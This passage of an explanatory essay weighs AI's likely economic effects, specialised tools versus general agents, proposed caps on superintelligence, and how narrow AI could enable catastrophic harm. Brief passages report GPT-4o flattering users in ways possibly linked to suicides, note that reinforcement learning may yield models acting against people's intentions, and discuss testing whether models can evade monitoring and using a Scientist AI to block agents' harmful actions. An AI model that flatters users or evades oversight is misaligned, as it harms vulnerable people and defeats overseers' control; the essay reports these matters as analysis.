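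Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies of how easily American firms replace workers with equipment, which put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that this elasticity is a different quantity from σ. When wages rise, firms also find new tasks for machines, which makes substitution look easier than it is among a fixed set of tasks. A lower value of σ therefore seems more defensible, though it may not hold for tasks machines have never done.

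The larger figures in the table also assume unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied only ten times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

A huge gain in output doesn't always mean rapid growth. A 100-fold rise over 17 years requires growth of about 31% a year, but the same rise over 80 years requires only about 6%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

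The economic value of greater intelligence may depend on how much physical work AI can do. Epoch AI's simulation assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, which its designers acknowledge is unrealistic. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil and Besiroglu call the difficulty of robotics one of the more compelling objections to their view, although they doubt that it would prevent explosive growth.

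The need for experiments may also limit the value of greater intelligence. Aghion and colleagues show that a superintelligence could still cause runaway growth if it kept finding better ways to do physical work. But they compare research to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't put more fish in the pond. If the remaining discoveries are rare, or if each requires a slow trial, even a brilliant researcher will make them slowly.

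Laws could also reserve work for people, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would give up such large gains for long. They note that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports to keep its industrial technology to itself, but smugglers defeated the bans. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules at home, where governments have restricted nuclear power for decades.

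Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Jones and Tonetti expect a slow start, which is compatible with this conclusion because the last few tasks can take decades to automate and still bring enormous growth once machines can do them.

### What do the figures for 2026 show?

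So far, the American economy looks fairly ordinary. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had once seemed vulnerable. In July, the economics writer Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that productivity growth was fairly robust but not amazing, and that long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

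AI's economic effect is easier to see in investment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its previous share. It also estimates that official figures understate annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. That correction is substantial when growth is around 2%, but it still leaves growth far below 20%. Much of this activity comes from building AI, so it is weak evidence of how much people gain from using it.

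AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of those gains because prices are falling fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Each year, a customer with a constant budget can buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality as the year before, while the seller's revenue from that customer stays the same. Revenue can also exaggerate the gains if many customers are only experimenting.

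In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and all six failed. This helps to explain why such capable systems have not changed the economy more, since a person would still have to check and repair what they produce. If a model drafts a report instantly, but checking and repairing it takes 40% of the time that writing it used to take, the whole job becomes only two and a half times as fast.

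A model that needed no checking would remove the checking bottleneck, so the last improvement in reliability could be worth more than all the earlier ones. Thompson quotes François Chollet's claim that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. Epoch AI's test results may not apply to every workplace, though, since an AI that can't do original research without supervision may still be able to sort invoices.

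None of these figures can settle the disagreement between economists and AI optimists, because ordinary growth could mean either that weak links are holding the economy back or that AI can't yet do enough tasks. The next few years should provide more evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's faster forecast, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, so continued growth of 2% would be strong evidence against that forecast.

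### How long will adoption take?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason why the economy has changed so little. Inventing an AI method takes much less time than turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work takes longer still. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

Their main historical example is electricity, which hardly affected productivity statistics for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric power. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

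Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People have since begun to use it for more substantial work. In an Epoch AI survey published in August 2026, one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. But reorganising a company is still much harder than handing some tasks to AI.

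Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly copied the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Safety also limits how fast a system can learn from experience. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them crash freely.

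This is good evidence about hospitals and roads, but the comparison with electricity may lead us to underestimate how quickly AI will spread. Companies can use AI through computers they already own, and AI can write much of the software that connects it to their other systems. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't change their habits just because a product is available, and that companies must still learn which mistakes AI makes.

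Narayanan still held this view in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, and allows that this or another discontinuity could make AI's effects very different from what they have been so far.

Slow adoption is a weaker limit than a permanent bottleneck because it delays the benefits without reducing their eventual size. It also holds back careful organisations more than attackers, who don't need a regulator's approval. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links could slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage.

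### Could AI be worth a great deal without being much smarter?

Smith's July 2026 essay starts from the possibility that people are already close to the limit of useful intelligence. He doesn't know whether that is true, but argues that AI could greatly raise productivity even if it is. He describes several ways this could happen, and says that none of them depends on AI being smarter than people.

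One advantage of AI is that it can be copied cheaply. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, while companies can add artificial ones by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. Robots could extend the advantage to physical work, and a large data centre could control a robot the size of an ant. Smith expects something like another industrial revolution, but doesn't expect output to become infinite.

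Another limit is the difficulty of capturing tacit know-how, the skills people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them, because each employee knows different tricks and may not notice using them.

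Smith suggests that companies could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and that AI could combine the recordings and recommend improvements. Weaker companies could then catch up with the leaders much faster. But they might also copy the leaders' innovations more easily, which could leave all companies with less reason to innovate.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard tacit knowledge as an obstacle because AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation. Smith is probably right that better recording would help AI learn it where sensors can capture what matters. But Zeiss has strong reasons to keep recordings of its mirror polishing secret, and testing a new polishing method would still require polishing a real mirror.

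Smith also thinks AI could find "cloud laws", patterns that are too complex for people to understand but regular enough to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication, with little success, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone knowing exactly how. Smith speculates that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might have similar patterns. A group of scientists couldn't easily find such patterns by working together, because each scientist would have to understand part of the pattern and explain it to the others.

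This is the most speculative of his suggestions, since success with language doesn't show that economies are equally predictable. It is also the hardest to separate from greater intelligence. Smith attributes the advantage to a computer's ability to handle huge amounts of data, but a machine that found useful patterns no group of people could find would be superhuman at that task. His argument is stronger for copying, which would be valuable even if each copy were only as able as an average worker.

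### More intelligence or smarter intelligence?

Greater intelligence can mean more AI workers of the same ability or AI workers that are each better at thinking. The two have separate marginal returns, and either can be valuable when the other is not.

Suppose a tax office has a million unanswered letters that any competent clerk could answer. Doubling the number of AI clerks would halve the wait, but replacing them with geniuses who worked at the same speed would make little difference. Now suppose a drug company can run 100 clinical trials a year, and 10 of them succeed. Doubling the number of AI researchers who propose drugs would achieve nothing if they were no better at choosing which ones to test. Researchers who chose well enough to raise the success rate to 20% would double the number of new drugs without any extra trials.

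A bottleneck can make greater intelligence more valuable. For example, when a company can run only a few trials, it has more reason to choose them well. Calculations that assume the weakest link limits output can omit this effect if they treat AI only as a cheaper way of doing the same tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth depends mainly on how quickly the economy can build more AI workers, which need only be about as productive as people. If they are right, AI could transform the economy without being superintelligent. They list the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. Their rough intuition is that a brain twice as large might be four times as valuable, but they admit that this could be quite naive.

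Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient models. The upper figure for leading models is close to the size of the American labour force, though AI can work around the clock. Epoch AI also argues in another report that even millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. A company with 50 million of them might gain more from improving their judgement than from adding another 50 million.

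## Could specialised tools deliver most of the benefits?

Several researchers have proposed building powerful specialised AI tools instead of a general superintelligence. They expect these tools to bring most of the benefits with much less danger, since a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't take over a power grid. Specialised programs have already done a lot for biology and weather forecasting. But they might not do as much in other fields, and companies might not settle for them if general agents worked better.

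### Limits on breadth, autonomy or both

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed early case for specialised tools. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating documents. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service stops when it has translated the document, whereas an agent whose goal is to make a publisher as rich as possible has no point at which it must stop.

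Drexler restricts the form of superintelligence much more than its level. He expects the whole collection of services to reach superintelligent levels, because some services would develop new ones. In a talk published as Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in "comprehensive AI services" as "general" has in AGI. He also accepts that a service may know about things outside its task. For example, a translation service that knows some medicine will do better with a surgeon's notes, even though it only translates. Companies would still make agents for particular jobs, but no single agent would be at the centre.

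The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he treats as AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). What he calls Tool AI can be very capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three and people can control it. A self-driving car, for instance, has autonomy but can only drive. He would enforce these limits with caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, and rules that get tougher as the risk rises.

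Caps on computing power look harder to set than they did in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than that to the government. A cap at that level would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved, and eventually it might also block large but harmless tools.

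Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would limit only an AI's autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could far exceed people in every science, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world.

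Bengio's group also suggests using the Scientist AI to guard other AI systems. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. The threshold would need to be extremely low. If an agent took a million actions a day and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, it would do harm about 100 times a day.

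Microsoft's version limits both breadth and autonomy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who led the company's AI division, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that would usually specialise in a field such as medicine or clean energy and work within set limits. One of his examples was a diagnostic system that Nori and colleagues had described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). It solved up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 doctors, working without colleagues or reference books, averaged 20%. But this specialised system got that score by using a general model, OpenAI's o3, to simulate a panel of doctors.

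| Proposal | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Narrow task for each service, nearly everything for the collection | Bounded for each service |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Can be high if autonomy or intelligence is low | Can be high if breadth or intelligence is low |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | No limit | None |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Usually one field | Limited |

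In an endorsement on the website Keep the Future Human, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the hope behind Aguirre's proposal: "we can get those enormous benefits without creating artificial general intelligence". The best evidence for or against this claim is what specialised systems have done so far.

### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind completed in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

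AlphaFold starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the protein chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change at one often needs a matching change at the other. A neural network combines thousands of these clues into a three-dimensional structure, refines it several times and gives a confidence score for each part.

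In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later published predictions for over 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved in the previous fifty years.

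Biologists often combine these predictions with experiments. A group at Oxford had only blurry data on a protein that malaria parasites need in order to develop inside mosquitoes. AlphaFold helped the group work out the protein's shape and choose which part to use in a vaccine. In 2025 Google DeepMind cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab which found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This may be partly because productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner.

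AlphaFold's predictions are not always accurate enough for designing drugs. *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) found that even the most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and that roughly a tenth of these predictions had serious errors.

Even a perfect protein structure would leave most of the work of developing a drug still to do. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including six months to find the structure of its target. Making that step instant would save about 4% of the time. AlphaFold can save much more when a project would otherwise have been impossible or when the structure reveals a better target, but a structure can't show whether blocking the protein will help patients.

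### Weather

Forecasters traditionally divide the atmosphere into boxes and use a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each box. This works well and has improved slowly. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet found in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, learned from about 40 years of past weather instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and then repeats the process from its own prediction. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single specialised chip. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) found that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations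 of variable, altitude and lead time.

GenCast (2024), a later system, produces many possible forecasts instead of one, so a forecaster can estimate for a mayor how likely a flood is by counting how many of them include it. It beat the best physics-based system of this kind on 97% of 1,320 measures.

Public agencies have since begun using such systems. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose forecasts Google DeepMind had been trying to beat, began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre found that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

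In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, five-day forecasts of storm positions from Google DeepMind's AI model were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to an early analysis that Ars Technica reported that November. The American model had an unusually bad season, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

In the same year, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. Such forecasts are valuable only if farmers can act on them, and there is some evidence that they do. In an earlier experiment in the Indian state of Telangana, Burlig and colleagues (2024) found that farmers who received a worse forecast than they had expected planted about a fifth less land.

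AI weather models still depend on physics-based software, which helped to reconstruct the records they learn from and supplies most of them with their starting conditions. They are also less reliable in unprecedented weather. *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that physics-based models were still better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind, and these are often the forecasts people need most.

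AlphaFold and the weather models worked without general intelligence, but they had decades of carefully organised public data and a clear way to score each prediction, both of which a tool for negotiating peace treaties would lack.

### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

A system can also be narrow because of what people let it do. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, doctors check a weekly sample.

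These reviews should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 63% chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be only a 39% chance of seeing any among the first 500. The short list protects better against rare mistakes because it limits the harm each one can do.

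A much more intelligent AI would add little to this pilot, since it would have to choose from the same list. Patients benefit mainly because the service is quick and easy to get. Utah could increase that benefit by allowing the AI to treat more conditions. It already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines.

### Do agents beat tools?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to you. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents.

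Part of his argument is about speed. Suppose a program takes one second to choose each step of a job and a person takes a minute to approve it. A job with 100 steps takes 100 seconds if the program works alone and 6,100 seconds if the person approves every step. A company that insists on approval will lose business to one that doesn't, at least where customers care about speed and mistakes do little harm.

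Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses what to read, which experiments to run or which line of reasoning to pursue can learn more from the same amount of computing than one that passively receives data. The success of reinforcement learning, which lets models learn from their own attempts, supports his argument. Faisal cites figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index of ability, although the three models predict text about equally well.

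That is still compatible with some kinds of tool. A company can train a model by reinforcement learning and then sell it as an adviser that only answers questions. But a user can easily turn a good adviser into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. This is a particular problem for Bengio's proposal, because a limit on autonomy has to restrain users as well as developers.

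Drexler thought the pressure to give up control would be weaker than this. He argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that they can guide and monitor fast research without taking part in every step. The arithmetic supports him when important decisions are rare. The 100-step job takes 160 seconds instead of 6,100 if a person approves only one step. A drug company can easily spend a week choosing which disease to work on, since the choice commits it for years.

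But somebody has to know in advance which steps are important. That is fairly easy for a drug company but much harder for a team of agents writing software, where a harmless-looking line can create a serious security flaw. The 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof worked far too fast for anyone to follow, though a computer could check the result.

### Do general models beat specialised ones?

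Breadth can also improve performance. In competition mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and finished within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. By September 2026, the general model GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of a much harder set of research-level problems.

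Specialised software remains useful in mathematics, but mostly as something general models use, such as a program that checks their proofs.

Specialised models still lead in protein structure and weather, as far as published results show. AlphaFold won a protein structure prediction contest in 2020, and the strongest entries in the 2024 round were built largely on AlphaFold or used similar methods. The European weather centre uses an AI model trained specifically on weather.

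The form of the data probably explains much of the difference. People write mathematics down as text, so a model that learns from text learns a lot of mathematics. But hardly any of the atmosphere's history exists as text. One step of a GraphCast forecast contains about 236 million numbers, so a ten-day forecast contains more than 9 billion. A language model would need an impractical amount of computation to write them all out, even if it got them right.

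Breadth helps within a field. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's Aurora, which learned from more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. With some additional training, Aurora beat existing forecasts of air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. It is much broader than GraphCast, but it can't write an email or plan a business. A good specialised tool may therefore need to be fairly broad without being general.

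A general agent can use AlphaFold without replacing it, by running it, reading the result and deciding which protein to look at next. Drexler's collection of services might end up working like this, with a general model choosing among thousands of specialised ones. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a later post that applies his ideas to large language models, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But if one model chooses all the services and decides what they are for, the collection starts to look like the single agent he wanted to avoid.

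Specialised tools could probably provide a large share of the scientific benefits people expect from superintelligence, especially in fields with plenty of data. They seem much less likely to provide the enormous economic growth that some economists consider possible, because such growth would require AI to do nearly every kind of work. Enough narrow services could in principle cover the whole economy, but somebody would have to build and connect them, and nobody would build a separate service for each of the odd jobs that take up much of an office manager's day.

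### What would a limit on superintelligence forgo?

Some people want to limit superintelligence directly and leave companies free to build anything short of it. In October 2025, Aguirre's institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bengio signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The statement supports AI tools and sets no end date for the ban.

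OpenAI proposed a looser limit in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

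OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If the model gave probability *p*₁ to the first piece that actually came next, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The pretraining loss that OpenAI published is the logarithm of perplexity.

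Kaplan replied in December that loss is a useful measure but would be a poor limit by itself, partly because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and a score of 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but would probably miss some subtler ones.

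Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of his reply. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

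Larsen and colleagues share several of these concerns but still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having, since companies could improve it later. They worry more that when the limit ends, a company could advance very quickly by using all at once the better methods that researchers had discovered but not been allowed to use.

The harm from any delay to superintelligence depends on how useful the permitted tools are. Suppose medicine would progress at ten times its old speed with superintelligence and three times its old speed with tools. During a five-year ban on superintelligence, the tools would deliver 15 years' worth of ordinary progress instead of 50. Superintelligence would then need three and a half years to make up the difference, so treatments developed after the ban would reach patients three and a half years later than they would have without it. If the tools added nothing,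 the delay would be four and a half years.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* could therefore sacrifice the most, because the ban might last for decades. People would go without anything that only superintelligence could discover for as long as scientists or the public remained unconvinced. The ban would not affect AlphaFold, weather models or Utah's prescribing pilot. It would also allow general models that matched good professionals, although a cautious regulator might stop those too if nobody could tell how close they were to superintelligence.

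A limit on perplexity would also leave the best specialised tools unaffected, since AlphaFold and GraphCast don't predict text. The improvements lost would mostly be in general models. At the rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, six months without any improvement in OpenAI's loss would now prevent about as much improvement as three and a half years would have before 2026. Companies could still use reinforcement learning to get more from their existing models, so customers would lose less than that comparison suggests.

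Kaplan's broader measures would close that gap, but a strict limit based on them would give up more of the benefits of general models. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring would be more selective, holding back only models that people could no longer monitor reliably. Kaplan also mentions a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. That would delay the next generation of models, but hospitals, for example, could use the new ones in the meantime if the companies released them.

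## Does serious harm require general or superhuman ability?

A person can do serious harm with a machine that is useless outside one field, as long as it helps at a step where the person would otherwise have failed. The person also needs access to something dangerous, such as a weapon, the controls of a power station or the trust of a great many people. Proposals to stop short of superintelligence assume that the worst dangers lie beyond the stopping point, which is probably true of some of them.

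### A plan with five steps

Suppose a plan to do harm has five steps, all of which must succeed. One step has a 2% chance of success and the other four have 50% each. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125

or 1 in 800. The table shows what happens if a machine improves some of the steps.

| Improvement | Chance that the plan works | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
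| None | 1 in 800 | 1 |
| One of the 50% steps becomes certain | 1 in 400 | 2 |
| All four of the 50% steps become certain | 1 in 50 | 16 |
| The 2% step rises to 50% | 1 in 32 | 25 |

A machine that gets the hard step of a harmful plan right half the time is more useful to the person carrying it out than one that does every other step perfectly. The first machine can be well below an expert's level, because it only has to be much better at that step than the person using it.

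The same machine could also be useless. If another step in the plan requires a key that never leaves a guarded safe, the whole plan will fail. Researchers often measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a task. They can infer little about danger from the uplift at one step unless they know the chances of success at the others.

Repeated attempts can make up for a lack of ability when failure has little consequence. A step with a 2% chance of success per try has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries, so a mediocre program that tries again every minute will soon get past it. This works for guessing passwords, where a wrong guess may have no consequences, but it works badly for smuggling, where a failure usually ends in arrest.

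The number of groups trying also matters. If 20 separate groups attempt the original plan, there is about a 2.5% chance that at least one succeeds. If all of them have the machine that raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50%, that figure rises to about 47%.

These figures treat the steps as independent, but real steps often aren't, since somebody who can manage the hard step is probably better than average at the rest. By the same arithmetic, defenders can return the plan's chance of success to 1 in 800 without changing the AI if they reduce one of the remaining 50% steps to 2%.

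### Catastrophic tools

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for an AI to cause a disaster, so people who doubt that AGI is coming are wrong to dismiss every severe risk from AI, as they sometimes do. Since AI's abilities are uneven, Transformer expects the first risks to whole societies to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

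The toddler is dangerous because of the gun, though, and the obvious precaution is to lock up the gun. Some of Transformer's other examples involve neither a weapon nor a malicious user. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, flattered people so heavily that it may have played a part in several suicides. It didn't need great intelligence to do this, only access to a very large number of people's private conversations.

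AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, sets out the general argument that AI endangers humanity because it will speed up the development of other technologies that would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and will give more people access to them. The argument doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

The page gives several versions of the argument:

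- AI brings dangerous inventions forward, so people have less time to prepare for them.
- AI gives small groups great destructive power, or helps to invent something that does, without giving everyone else a defence.
- AI replaces human labour in projects that most people would refuse to join.
- AI speeds up the discovery of powerful technologies, which can cause catastrophic accidents.

AI should also speed up the invention of defences, but whether that is enough depends on how much of the work of producing them is research. Suppose a weapon takes ten years of research, while a defence against it takes five years of research and four years of construction. The defence is ready a year before the weapon. If AI makes research five times as fast but construction no faster, the weapon is ready after two years and the defence after five.

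AI Impacts also notes that many technologies speed up progress and nobody knows how large most of these effects are. These points weaken the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's survival, because killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. They do less to weaken the claim that tools can cause serious harm.

### What if destruction became easy?

The version about small groups comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

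He illustrates this with an alternative history. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if governments tried to keep the method secret, other physicists would eventually work it out. People would still find pieces of glass if governments banned it, and many cities would probably be destroyed.

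The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

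Danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Civilisation might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, but if the same effort produced something that could kill billions in a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

AI could add to the danger just by making more people able to attack. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance. If 1,000 people have the necessary skill, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them would do it. If 10 million people have it, about ten would. This assumes that willing people are as capable as everyone else, and many of them may be too disorganised to finish a long project. But Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

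Finding a black ball might take great intelligence, even though using one would take hardly any. If physics or biology contains an easy route to mass destruction that generations of scientists have missed, a system that is superhuman in that one science might be the first to discover it. Fear of narrow AI is then partly a fear of systems that are superhuman in some fields but not all.

Other vulnerabilities don't involve anyone who wants destruction for its own sake. Nuclear powers have been reluctant to strike first partly because the other side's submarines would survive and retaliate. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side might then attack out of fear that the other was about to. A program that could only find submarines in sonar recordings could have this effect.

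People can also cause disasters by mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A more intelligent adviser might have caught the mistake, so more intelligence can make people safer in such cases.

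Bostrom thinks trying to halt all technological development would be hopeless and extremely harmful. A general defence against "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would take much stronger global governance and preventive policing. For some black balls, that policing would mean watching everybody in real time. Many people would want to try something less drastic first.

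### Attackers don't have to wait

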